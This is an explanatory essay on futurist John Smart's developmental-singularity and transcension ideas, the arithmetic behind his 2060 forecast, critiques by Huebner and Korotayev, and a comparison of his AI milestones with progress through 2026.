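# John Smart's singularity forecast and transcension hypothesis

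## Who is John Smart, and what does he mean by a developmental singularity?

John M. Smart is an American futurist who has written since 1999 about accelerating change, the tendency of technology to develop ever faster. He thinks the most complex systems in the universe generally share this tendency. He is best known for two claims. One is a forecast that machines will act on their own and surpass human intelligence around 2060, an event that he and other futurists call the technological singularity. The other is a conjecture that advanced civilisations will eventually turn inward, towards ever smaller and denser computing, until outside observers can no longer see them. He first called this idea the developmental singularity and later the transcension hypothesis. He published it under the second name in the journal *Acta Astronautica* in 2012.

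### Career and organisations

Smart came to these questions from outside academic physics and computer science. Danaylov (2022), in *John Smart*, lists a business degree from Berkeley, the equivalent of a master's in physiology and medicine from the University of California, San Diego, and a master's in futures studies from the University of Houston. Before turning to futurism, he co-founded Hyperlearning, a tutoring and test preparation company. AbeBooks' *John Smart* adds that at San Diego he studied under James Grier Miller, a pioneer of living systems theory, which looks for common principles in cells, organisms and societies. In his later work, Smart likewise describes organisms, cultures and machines in the same terms.

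In 1999 Smart started SingularityWatch.com, which Edge's *John Smart* calls the first website for a fully multidisciplinary study of accelerating change. The site later became accelerationwatch.com, the address given in *Who We Are*, another short biography. A newsletter and a network of monthly discussion groups called the Future Salons followed from 2001, and a nonprofit came after them.

Accounts of when the nonprofit began differ by a year. *Understanding the Singularity* (Chou, 2003), notes on a talk Smart gave at Stanford University that May, dates the Institute for Accelerating Change to 2002. The Acceleration Studies Foundation dates itself to 2003. These are almost certainly one organisation under two names, because the Institute advertised the 2003 Accelerating Change conference that the foundation counts as its own. The new name was in use by 2004, when *Accelerating Change 2004*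 (Acceleration Studies Foundation, 2004) listed Smart as founder and president. An informal start in 2002 and a formal founding in 2003 would explain both dates.

The foundation held three conferences at Stanford between 2003 and 2005. In 2008 Smart helped start Evo Devo Universe, a research community that studies predictable and unpredictable change in complex systems. It has been called the Evo-Devo Institute since 2024. Smart has spent much of his working life teaching foresight, the professional practice of thinking about possible and probable futures. According to an earlier page also titled *John Smart* (Danaylov, 2012), he taught at the University of Advancing Technology in Arizona and advised Singularity University. He has lectured at the Naval Postgraduate School since 2012 and runs Foresight University, a training company he founded in 2015 or 2016.

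### What "singularity" meant before Smart

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation breaks down, often because a value becomes infinite. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to technology. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about progress so rapid that it appeared to approach "some essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

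In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030, through computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. After it, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He argued that animals adapt to problems about as slowly as natural selection works,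 while humans can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would leave humans behind as humans left the animals. Vinge thought speed would be the lesser difference, and doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If a superhuman mind differs from a human one in kind, people have no basis for extrapolating what it will do.

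Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, repeats the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's division of views on the singularity into three schools: accelerating change (the inventor Ray Kurzweil), event horizon (Vinge) and intelligence explosion (Good). Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of the word and puts Smart next to Kurzweil under accelerating change. The placement is fair, because Smart is interested in a trend that he traces back through the history of the universe, in which the arrival of superhuman machines is one stage.

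In his Stanford talk, as Chou recorded it, Smart listed six types of singularity. Mathematical singularities are equations that lead to infinities, and physical singularities are discontinuities such as phase transitions. Cosmological singularities include black holes and the Big Bang, and computational singularities concern the universe considered as a computing system. The developmental singularity is a "convergent process of accelerating change". The technological singularity, which is what futurists usually mean by "singularity", is "effective machine consciousness".

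He then broke that usual sense into at least seven ingredients: AI that can compete with humans, discontinuity, unknowability, convergence, hierarchy, instantaneity and reproduction. He assigned the last four to the developmental singularity. On this analysis, a person could drop unknowability and keep the rest, which is roughly what Smart did.

Smart's definition of the technological singularity has changed over the years. He earlier defined it in terms of "machine consciousness," which is hard to test for. The sign he gave in 2003 was that AIs will claim to be self-aware, but a program could make that claim without being conscious. By 2009 he was writing of computing systems that may surpass human cultural intelligence, performance and autonomy. An observer can measure at least the last two.

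### Where Smart departs from Vinge

In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) placed the singularity 20 to 140 years ahead, between 2021 and 2141, depending on the forecaster. Technological change would then be effectively instantaneous to present-day biological humans. Others had proposed that whatever came afterwards must be incomprehensible to existing humanity, but Smart disagreed, without giving an argument at that point.

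A few paragraphs later he seems to take some of this back, conceding that biological humans will not meaningfully understand the computer-driven world of the near future unless they become in some way more than human. The two statements are compatible only if they concern different things. People alive today might be unable to understand how a superhuman civilisation works but still able to foresee its general direction, much as a child who cannot follow an adult's reasoning can still know that adults grow old. Smart's account of evolution and development gives a reason for this distinction.

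### Evolution and development

In *Evo Devo Universe?*, a chapter of NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, Smart (2009) divides change into two kinds of process. Evolutionary processes are random within limits, creative and divergent, and nobody can predict what variety they will generate. Developmental processes are directional and convergent. They bring separate processes together into a small set of outcomes, which an observer with the right data or theory can predict statistically.

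Smart's standard example is identical twins. They start with the same genes, but chance events among cells and molecules give them different fingerprints, fine organ structure and brain wiring. The twins are still much alike in overall appearance, rate of maturation, lifespan and some main psychological traits. Smart takes the central puzzle of evolutionary developmental biology ("evo-devo") to be how locally unpredictable processes can produce predictable overall results.

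Smart reasons about the future by analogy with biological development. A biologist who has recorded the number and order of stages in an organism's life cycle can predict the next stage, even without being able to predict the position of a single cell. If a civilisation, or the universe, develops as well as evolves, some of its coming stages are predictable in the same way, even though most of the details are not. Smart's candidates for these stages include ever denser and more efficient computing platforms, and intelligence that is technological and no longer biological.

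Smart cites convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar features in separate lineages, as evidence that development reaches beyond the single organism. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has documented many cases, including eyes, jointed limbs and tool use. The streamlined body is the easiest to explain, because anything that needs to swim fast must have a shape that moves easily through water. Smart therefore expects streamlined bodies on every Earth-like planet with oceans. He argues that many of the same forms would appear on any two such planets, though countless details would differ.

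Convergence is good evidence that physics narrows what evolution can produce, but it only partly supports Smart's argument. Biologists know the stages of an embryo because they have watched many embryos develop, and they know that eyes recur because they have compared many lineages. Nobody has observed a second universe or a second technological civilisation, so Smart has only a single unfinished sequence and an analogy that suggests how it might continue.

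Smart leaves the hyphen out of "evo devo" to distinguish his speculative philosophy from the established biology, and he writes that models of his general type proceed "more from ignorance and assumption than from knowledge". Biologists usually treat natural selection as the core of evolution, but Smart uses "evolution" only for the production of variety and attributes selection to the interplay of evolution with development. He acknowledges that most biologists do not accept development as a separate process on that scale.

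### STEM compression

Smart's long-range argument depends on STEM compression, one of the trends he counts as developmental. STEM stands for space, time, energy and matter; in his early work he called it MEST compression. He claims that the leading systems of each era use less of all four per computation than earlier ones did. In the 2001 essay, he defines computation broadly as forming an encoded internal representation of the outside world, so cells and brains compute as well as machines. Because the claim is about the amount used per computation, a civilisation's total consumption can still rise if it computes a great deal more.

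The history of computers is the clearest example. Smart counted five kinds of hardware, or substrates, over the previous century. Mechanical calculators used turning wheels, and electromechanical machines used electric current to open and close metal switches. Vacuum tubes controlled a stream of electrons with no moving parts, and transistors did the same job inside a small piece of solid material. Integrated circuits then put many transistors on one chip. Over the series, each switching step came to need vastly less room, time, power and material, although not every change improved all four. A vacuum tube, for example, was far faster than a mechanical switch but hardly smaller.

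Smart argued in 2001 that the growth of computation would not stop when a particular technology reached its limits. Biological populations grow along an S-curve, fast at first and then levelling off as resources run short, and Smart himself expected the miniaturisation of integrated circuits to reach its limit around 2010. He dismissed both points as "astonishingly irrelevant" because such limits apply to one material or niche, while information processing is not tied to any particular material. When one substrate runs out of room, he said, the process moves to another that does more with less. In the Stanford talk he added that populations stall because they exhaust their niche or meet rivals of similar complexity, and that computation avoids this because each new substrate needs fewer resources and faces no comparable competitor.

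The argument establishes that a limit on chips is not by itself a limit on computing. But four past transitions are weak evidence for a law that a successor technology will always be ready in time. The next transition has not yet tested that law, because chipmakers kept improving integrated circuits well past 2010 and the most capable computers still run on them.

There is also a version of the S-curve that a change of material would not avoid. Sandberg considers the possibility that the universe holds only a finite stock of useful facts, *K*. If knowledge *X* grows in proportion both to what people already know and to what remains to be found, then

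*X*′(*t*) = *r*(*K* − *X*(*t*))*X*(*t*),

where *r* is a growth rate. While *X* is small, *K* − *X* is nearly equal to *K* and growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when half the facts are in, and it fades to nothing as *X* approaches *K*. Someone living on the early part of this curve would see just the acceleration that Smart describes. The known physical limits on storing information are, by contrast, very remote: Sandberg puts the bound for a one-kilogram, one-metre system at about 10<sup>43</sup> bits. Smart is therefore on firm ground against the nearby limits and on much weaker ground if he means that there are none. He closed the Stanford talk by asking his audience what they would measure to tell an S-curve from a J-curve, one that only gets steeper.

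### A dated event and an undated process

Smart's 2003 slides list the two singularities separately. He dates the technological singularity to "circa 2060", when AIs claim self-awareness and autonomous machine intelligence emerges on Earth. He dates the developmental singularity only to "post 2060". Chou recorded under that heading the idea that humanity's destiny lies in "inner space" and will arrive "incredibly soon in cosmological time". In the 2009 chapter, Smart describes the end state as a computing system analogous to a black hole, which he again expects very soon in cosmological time. Since the universe is billions of years old, that could mean a thousand years or a million.

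He also holds the two with different degrees of confidence. The 2009 chapter presents three hypotheses: that the universe processes information, that it both evolves and develops, and that its intelligence is headed for the dense end state. Each presupposes the one before, and Smart calls each more speculative and less well grounded than the last, which makes the third, the developmental singularity, the most speculative. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books* lists his short 2003 introduction to autonomous machine intelligence separately from his 2004 summary of the developmental singularity, which he titled *What I Believe But Cannot Prove*.

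Readers easily confuse the technological singularity with the developmental singularity, partly because Smart calls both "singularities" and listed features of the developmental one among the ingredients of the technological one. Either could happen without the other. If machines surpass people in 2040 and their successors then spread across the galaxy, the technological singularity will have come early and the developmental singularity hypothesis will be false. If no such machine exists by 2100, Smart's date will have been wrong, but a civilisation could still turn inward later.

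## How did Smart arrive at 2060?

Smart reached 2060 by dividing the past two million years into ages, each shorter than the one before, continuing the shortening into the future, and placing the technological singularity where the ages run out. He called this table of ages the developmental spiral. In a talk at Stanford in May 2003, he presented it as an unexplained physical phenomenon, alongside the astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, with science occupying only the last ten seconds.

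The details come from Chou, who took notes in the audience and filled them in with text copied from Smart's website, so an odd date may be Chou's mistake. Chou gives only starting dates for the first six ages, so their lengths in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| Age | Dates | Length in years | Subcycles in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hominid | from 2,000,000 years ago | about 1,900,000 | |
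| Archaic | from 100,000 years ago | about 75,000 | |
| Tribal | from 25,000 years ago | about 18,000 | |
| Agricultural | from 7,000 years ago | about 4,000 | |
| Empires | from 3,000 years ago | about 1,500 | |
| Artifice | from 1,500 years ago | about 900 | |
| Scientific | 1390–1770 | 380 | 110, 100, 90, 80 |
| Industrial | 1770–1950 | 180 | 70, 60, 50 |
| Information | 1950–2020 | 70 | 40, 30 |
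| Symbiotic | 2020–2050 | 30 | 20, 10 |
| Autonomy | 2050–2060 | 10 | 5, 2, 1 |
| Technological singularity | about 2060 | | |

Chou's entry for the Scientific Age needed correcting because it gives the dates as 1500 to 1770, which is 270 years, but the length as 380 years. The four subcycles before 1770 add up to 380 years and begin in 1390. Smart labelled the earliest of them, 1390–1500, the "Final Pre-Scientific Revolution", which may be why the heading starts at 1500.

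### The arithmetic of the subcycles

Each subcycle is ten years shorter than the last. Eleven of them take the series from 1390 to the middle of this century:

110 + 100 + 90 + … + 20 + 10 = 660, and 1390 + 660 = 2050.

The next term would be zero, so this rule ends in 2050, ten years before 2060. For the final decade, Smart switched to cycles of five, two and one years, which add up to eight years and end in 2058. If the same pattern then repeated at a tenth of the scale, and again at a hundredth, the whole run would still take less than nine years. "About 2060" is the rounded end date of that run.

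This kind of arithmetic can only give a date when change becomes continuous. Smart predicted autonomous machines because he also expected each technology after 2050 to depend less on human support than the one before, as it would increasingly regulate, repair and direct itself. His implied reasoning seems to be that people cannot design, adopt and adjust to a new technological order every year, so machines must run the cycles if they become that short. Anyone who doubts that the cycles will shorten that much therefore has no reason, based on the spiral, to expect autonomous machines in 2060 or at any other date.

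Smart does not seem to have meant the scheme as an exact model. The text that Chou reproduces calls the sequence of cycles a "caricature". When Smart gave the talk, eight of the eleven subcycles were over and the ninth, 1990–2020, was under way.

### How firm is the date?

The subcycles shrink by a fixed number of years, but the ages seem to shrink by a roughly steady ratio. From the Scientific Age to the Autonomy Age, each is between 2.1 and 3 times shorter than the one before. This pattern depends on how Smart grouped the subcycles. He put four into the Scientific Age, three into the Industrial Age and two into each of the next two. If he had paired them off from 1390, the ages would have lasted 210, 170, 130, 90 and 50 years, with ten years left over. Each would have been 40 years shorter than the one before, with no steady ratio between them.

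Suppose all the same that division is the right rule. If the ages after 2020 start at 30 years and each is *r* times shorter than the last, their total length is

30 + 30/*r* + 30/*r*² + … = 30*r*/(*r* − 1),

and they end in the year 2020 + 30*r*/(*r* − 1). For *r* = 2 that is 2080, for *r* = 3 it is 2065, and for *r* = 4 it is 2060. Smart's own table does not settle which value to use. Between the Scientific and Symbiotic Ages the average factor is about 2.3, which gives a date in the early 2070s. A factor of 4 is larger than any step since 1390. Earlier steps range from 1.7 to 25. And no factor, however large, brings the end before 2050, because the first 30-year age alone lasts until then.

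The boundaries between ages matter even more. If the ratio between the Industrial Age (180 years) and the Information Age (70 years) holds from then on, the remaining ages last 70²/(180 − 70), or about 45 years, and end around 2065. If the Information Age began in 1940 instead of 1950, the same calculation gives 2091; if it began in 1960, it gives 2048, more than forty years earlier. A historian could defend either date, since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s and the first integrated circuits at the end of the 1950s.

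### What Smart is on record as forecasting

A wider range, 2040 to 2080, is often attributed to Smart. It appears in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, a *New Scientist* article (Adler, 2005). The range is centred on 2060, so it roughly fits the spiral, but it is Adler's paraphrase, not a quotation. Adler gives it in a sentence about both Smart and Kurzweil, and Kurzweil's own date in 2005 was 2045, so the range may cover both men. Adler also describes the singularity as a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, a view Smart had rejected four years earlier, so at least some of the wording is probably Adler's.

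There is even less evidence that Smart made his own forecast around 2000. In his 2001 essay, he gave a range of other people's estimates, from 20 to 140 years, and did not choose among them. The figure of about 2060 is documented from May 2003.

### Do the chosen milestones make the pattern?

The main objection to the spiral is that Smart chose both the events and the dividing lines, and someone else's choices would produce a different curve or none. Some of his lines look adjusted to fit. He named the mathematician Nicole Oresme as the figure for the subcycle of 1390–1500, but Oresme died in 1382. Newton's *Principia* came out in 1687, three years before the start of the subcycle Smart assigned it to. Both mismatches are small, but a rule that shortens each subcycle by exactly ten years needs boundaries accurate to within a few years, and historical periods rarely have boundaries that precise.

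People know recent events in more detail than remote ones and tend to rate them as more important, so almost any list of turning points will be crowded near the date it was compiled. If the list thins out steadily into the past, change will appear to accelerate even if its pace was constant.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California, tried a much longer list and got the opposite result. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events per year by world population to measure the average person's inventiveness. He reasoned that if technology has no limit, this rate should grow exponentially, since each inventor has more to build on. If there is a limit, the rate should rise, peak and fall in a bell curve.

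The bell curve fitted better. Adjusted for population growth, it peaked in 1873. Huebner projected that by 2024 the rate would drop below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. He estimated from the area under the curve that humanity had developed 85% of all economically feasible technology by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. US patents, which he considered a less subjective count, peaked relative to population in 1916.

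Huebner's evidence for a decline is stronger than his evidence for a limit. A bell curve always encloses a finite area, so fitting one to any data will imply that some percentage of technology has already been used up. The decline also depends heavily on dividing by population. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but world population nearly quadrupled between 1900 and 2000, so the number per person fell. Smart's spiral describes how quickly the world changes, for which the total number of innovations is at least as relevant as the number per person.

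### Smart's reply

Smart had a professional interest in the dispute, since *Who We Are* lists him in December 2005 on the editorial advisory board of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the journal that published Huebner. He replied in a review that the Acceleration Studies Foundation lists as *Measuring Innovation in an Accelerating World*. He accepted that innovation appeared to be declining but looked for reasons this might be misleading.

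Smart began with the patents. In the MetaFilter discussion thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, stbalbach (2005) summarised Smart's review, and another member quoted from it. Smart used different tables from the same patent office and found that patents per head were back to 95% of their 1914 peak. Huebner's last data point was an average for the 1990s, and Huebner himself had noticed an upswing. The newer figure is evidence against a continuing decline, but it gives little support to acceleration, because it means that Americans took ninety years to nearly regain their earlier rate.

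Smart's more interesting argument was that much innovation has become hard to see. He told Adler that designing, supplying and manufacturing a modern car involves a vast amount of computation, in steps so small and abstract that nobody records them as inventions. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, a column in the magazine *Reason*, reports a version of the same example, in which a Model T and a Toyota Prius are both automobiles but have very different technologies under their hoods. A list of inventions that counts the automobile only once leaves out the innovations made between those two cars.

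Huebner answered that it makes no difference whether a human or a machine produces an innovation, and that an innovation is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology do not notice it. The second claim seems hasty, since many small improvements can add up to a large one. But Smart's position also has a weakness, because if a rising count shows acceleration and a falling count shows only that progress is hidden, no count could be evidence against it.

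Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology whom Adler also interviewed, suggested measuring capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels or the cost of computation. He said some of these have improved exponentially and some have not. By that test, Smart has a good case for computing but a much weaker one for technology as a whole. Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary, a reasonable complaint that applies equally to Smart's spiral of eleven ages.

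Smart and Huebner were closer than their exchange suggests, since both could accept a slowdown in human invention. Smart thought that innovation led by people might level off as technology met more of their needs and they turned towards personal growth. Huebner offered a second reading of his own data, in which the limit lies in the human brain rather than in technology, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of invention again. They disagreed about whether machines were already making up for the slowdown.

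Later evidence has kept Huebner's question open. *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress*, an article from Australia's RMIT University, reports that US productivity growth fell to 1.4% in the two decades to 2025, from 2.1% in an earlier comparison period. It also cites a 2020 study in the *American Economic Review* as evidence that innovation is getting harder in fields from semiconductors to agriculture. However, productivity measures what the economy gets out of technology, and capable AI did not exist for most of those two decades.

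### The same milestones read as a slowdown

Theodore Modis, a Swiss physicist and futurologist, took a position between Smart and Huebner. He told Adler that the world's rate of change was at its peak, with as much change ahead as behind. He was describing the midpoint of an S-curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration. Sandberg lists this point as a separate meaning of "singularity".

Modis's criticism is awkward for the accelerationists because Kurzweil used his data. One of Kurzweil's best-known graphs, which shows "canonical milestones" from the origin of the galaxy to modern times, uses dates that Modis had published. Kurzweil inferred a singularity from the list, while Modis inferred a peak from the same list.

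Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, went back to that list and fitted an equation to it. Andrey Korotayev, who studies the mathematics of long-run history, took the time from each milestone to the next and divided one year by it, which gives a rate of major transitions per year. The best fit was

*y* = 2.054/(2029 − *t*),

where *y* is the rate and *t* the year. Around the year 29 the formula gives about one transition per thousand years, and around 1829 about one per century. In 2029 it divides by zero. Kurzweil had called his trend exponential, but an exponential curve stays finite at every date. Korotayev's curve is a hyperbola, which does go to infinity at a particular moment. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave almost the same curve, with the critical point in 2027.

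Smart's ages follow the same mathematics if each is shorter than the last by a constant factor, *r*. The rate at the start of an age then equals *r*/(*r* − 1) divided by the time left before the singularity. If Korotayev's constant of 2.054 describes intervals measured in this way, *r* is about 1.95. Applying that factor to Smart's 30-year age, starting in 2020, gives a date of about 2082. The two schemes have the same mathematical form, but their dates differ by half a century because they divide history at different points.

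Korotayev's fit has an *R*² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the intervals range from billions of years to decades. On scales that wide, any list that thins out smoothly into the past will lie near such a curve. The agreement between the two lists is better evidence, since Panov worked independently of Kurzweil, but both compilers could share a bias towards recent events.

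No real process can follow the formula all the way to its critical point, because it implies roughly one transition a year on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by December 2026, and infinitely many soon afterwards. Korotayev concludes that the critical point more likely marks an inflection, after which global development slows over the long term. This is an interpretation, since the equation contains no slowdown, but world population offers a precedent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar hyperbola to population growth, with a critical point also near 2027. As Sandberg notes, growth left that curve in the 1970s, decades before the critical date. Korotayev's claim concerns the long term, so a few years of very rapid progress in the 2020s would not refute it, but acceleration that continued through the 2030s and 2040s would.

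## How do his milestones compare with AI progress so far?

Smart's AI forecasts with dates come mainly from a 2003 talk at Stanford and a May 2006 interview at the Metaverse Roadmap Summit, a meeting about the future of virtual worlds. The slides from the talk, which Chou copied out, describe the machines of each period leading up to 2060. In the interview, whose transcript is in Elon University's *One of 24 Metaverse Summit question-answer sets*, Smart gave nearer dates. In the table, "early" means that something arrived well before Smart expected it, which still counts as an error in the date.

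| Forecast | Made | Expected | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People talk to computers in simple natural speech | 2006 | 2012–2019 | Siri (2011) and Alexa (2014) took spoken requests; ChatGPT (November 2022) could converse | Due: right for simple requests, about three years late for conversation |
| Children learn whatever they want by talking to the web | 2006 | 2015 | Phones answered short spoken questions; chatbots able to teach came in 2022–2023 | Due: seven or eight years late |
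| A personal assistant knows its user | 2006 | Some time after 2016 | Personal agents reached millions of people in 2026 | Due: right, but with no end date to miss |
| Many people have a "digital twin" that decides things for them | 2014 | By about 2019 | The same agents, in 2026 | Due: about seven years late |
| Language interfaces greatly extend what people can do | 2003 | 2020–2040 | ChatGPT and its successors | Under way, on time |
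| AI gains significant but limited autonomy | 2003 | 2040–2050 | By 2026 agents did day-long tasks and led part of AI research | Early by about 15 years |
| Technology becomes opaque to its overseers | 2003 | About 2050 | Already true of large neural networks | Early by decades |
| Safety and oversight become a central concern | 2003 | About 2050 | The head of a leading AI company asked for legal limits in 2026 | Early by about 25 years |
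| Technology supplies, repairs and directs itself | 2003 | From 2050 | Partly true of software | Not due |
| AI corrects its own mistakes and has strong ethical constraints | 2003 | 2050–2060 | Serious failures, then better test results | Not due |
| Machines take on human personalities (uploading) | 2003 | Weak forms from 2020, full form after 2060 | Chatbots can imitate individuals | Too vague to score |
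| An AI claims self-awareness | 2003 | About 2060 | Chatbots had produced such claims by 2022 | Met in words, but a poor test |

### Talking machines and digital twins

Smart set a low standard for the conversational interface. He said in 2006 that people and computers would speak a kind of pidgin and that "we won't think of them as smart". Siri, which Apple built into the iPhone in 2011, and Alexa, which Amazon launched in 2014, met that standard within his dates or slightly before them. In *Intelligent UI*, Gruber, one of Siri's creators, describes the same change Smart had in mind, in which users say what they want done and the machine works out which services to call.

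But Smart also expected computers to answer in a natural conversational tone, and people to use them to handle everything complex in their lives. The assistants of 2019 mostly dealt with single requests, such as setting a timer or playing a song. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the first program that let most people hold a long conversation with a machine on almost any subject.

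His picture of children in 2015 learning anything they wanted by talking to the web through a phone was further off. A phone in 2015 could tell a child the height of a mountain, but it could not find out why the child was confused by fractions and try another explanation. In 2023, the education charity Khan Academy introduced Khanmigo, an AI tutor built to do that. But in an essay for Elon University's *Being Human in 2035*, Smart (2025) complained that Khanmigo faced "strong adoption headwinds", and he expected this kind of teaching to reach only a privileged or courageous few over the following decade.

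Smart predicted how talking computers would work better than when they would arrive. *Human Performance Enhancement in 2032* (Smart 2004), a scenario written for US Army planners, has a narrator who looks back from 2032 and explains that computers "never needed to understand the words they used". They needed a very large record of human conversation and enough computing power to find the patterns in it. This roughly describes how developers now train language models. Smart credited the idea to computer scientists working on statistical language processing, so his own contribution was to adopt it early. He was wrong about what it would produce. The narrator compares talking to a computer in 2017 to dealing with a "slow-witted assistant", whereas the models eventually built this way also write software and prove theorems.

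Smart's dates for a personal assistant slipped repeatedly. In 2006 he looked forward to an avatar that would whisper a forgotten word in his ear "sometime after 2016", handle simple scheduling and screen strangers. In an essay quoted in Afflictor's *Twins Will Start Out Primitive*, he guessed that "CyberTwins", software with crude models of their users' values, would appear around 2015 to 2020. A press report, *'Digital twins' will make decisions for us* (2014), says he expected that within five years many people could have a twin to make decisions and hold conversations for them. In *Your Digital Twin*, a conference proposal from about the same time, he attributed a similar date to "many technologists". By 2020 companies had crude statistical models of people's preferences, but they used them mainly to recommend and advertise. Few people had software that acted for them as Smart had described.

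By January 2025 he had become too cautious. He wrote that AIs were "still not agentic", meaning that they did not yet act for people by themselves, and he expected personal AIs to remain weak and little used for at least ten years. That forecast proved wrong in less than two years. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects (*Fortune*, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026).

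### Autonomy ahead of schedule

In his 2003 slides, Smart predicted that intelligence amplification would come well before autonomous AI. He expected language interfaces to make people impressively more capable between 2020 and 2040. He expected "significant though still limited autonomy" to emerge only in the 2040s, in machines he still called semi-intelligent. His date for language interfaces has held up well, better than his 2006 forecast, which had them arriving sooner, but his date for autonomy looks about fifteen years too late.

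Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An earlier Anthropic report, *When AI builds itself*, cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete. METR put one Claude model at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. In March 2024, the best Claude model could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

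Claude's judgement also improved. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This matters for autonomy because a system that carries out instructions well but chooses badly still needs a person to choose each step.

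AI also solved open problems in mathematics during 2026. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao analysed it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026). These results are hard to reconcile with Smart's forecast of semi-intelligent machines in the 2040s. They are weaker evidence of autonomy, since a machine can solve a problem without choosing it or controlling anything else.

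Smart's timetable probably went wrong because he treated talking and acting as separate achievements, decades apart. Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Once a model could discuss code competently, developers could give it tools and train it further to write and run code by itself. The narrator of the 2004 scenario remarks that amplifying people and building intelligent machines are increasingly becoming the same thing, but Smart did not shorten his schedule to match.

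The stronger autonomy he expected from 2050 has not arrived. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a review of the year's evidence, reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Its examples include a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Two other features Smart predicted for 2050 are already here. He thought technology would by then depend on processes "increasingly opaque to top down human observers". Large neural networks are opaque in this way because training sets billions of numerical weights that engineers don't write and can't simply read. Smart also thought safety and oversight would "likely be one of our central concerns". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government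 power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says this is urgent because in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly.

### Has AI begun to improve itself?

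Smart changed his mind about self-improvement in little more than a year. In January 2025 he thought AI progress would be "incremental" for ten years, and that AI could not truly improve itself until researchers learned more from neuroscience and genetics. In an essay for Elon University's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Smart (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement had begun. His evidence was OpenAI's launch of a programming model, GPT‑5.3‑Codex, on 5 February 2026. He wrote that OpenAI had confirmed that the model debugged its own training and was a major contributor to its own design.

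OpenAI's account supports the first half better than the second. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model OpenAI's first that was "instrumental in creating itself", though the contributions it describes are more modest. Staff used early versions to debug the training run, manage deployment and diagnose test results. Researchers had Codex track patterns during training and propose fixes, and engineers used it to find software bugs and adjust computing capacity to demand. This is substantial help with building a model, but OpenAI does not describe the model choosing its own architecture, training goals or data.

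"Recursive" also means that each improved system makes the next improvement larger or faster, while people contribute less and less. In a January 2026 passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei said the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next "may be only 1–2 years away". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic later described full recursive self-improvement, limited only by computing power, as one of several scenarios. Smart's announcement was therefore premature, although Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research has since made it look less so.

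The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) objects that AI cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter. This seems right about a single model in use, whose weights normally stay fixed. It is less convincing about a company's whole line of models, because an earlier model can help build the next one without changing itself.

Neither of Smart's two essays mentions 2060 or offers another date. The later one is hard to reconcile with his old timetable. Its claim that humanity has entered the "Symbiocene", a term from the philosopher Glenn Albrecht, roughly fits the Symbiotic Age that starts in 2020 in his developmental spiral. But he placed self-generating technology at about 2050 in the spiral, and he now thinks "bio-humans are no longer the smartest and fastest-improving entities on Earth". Except for full autonomy, that is much of what he used to mean by the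 technological singularity. If he is right about 2026, 2060 is probably much too late a date for the singularity.

### Uploading and claims of self-awareness

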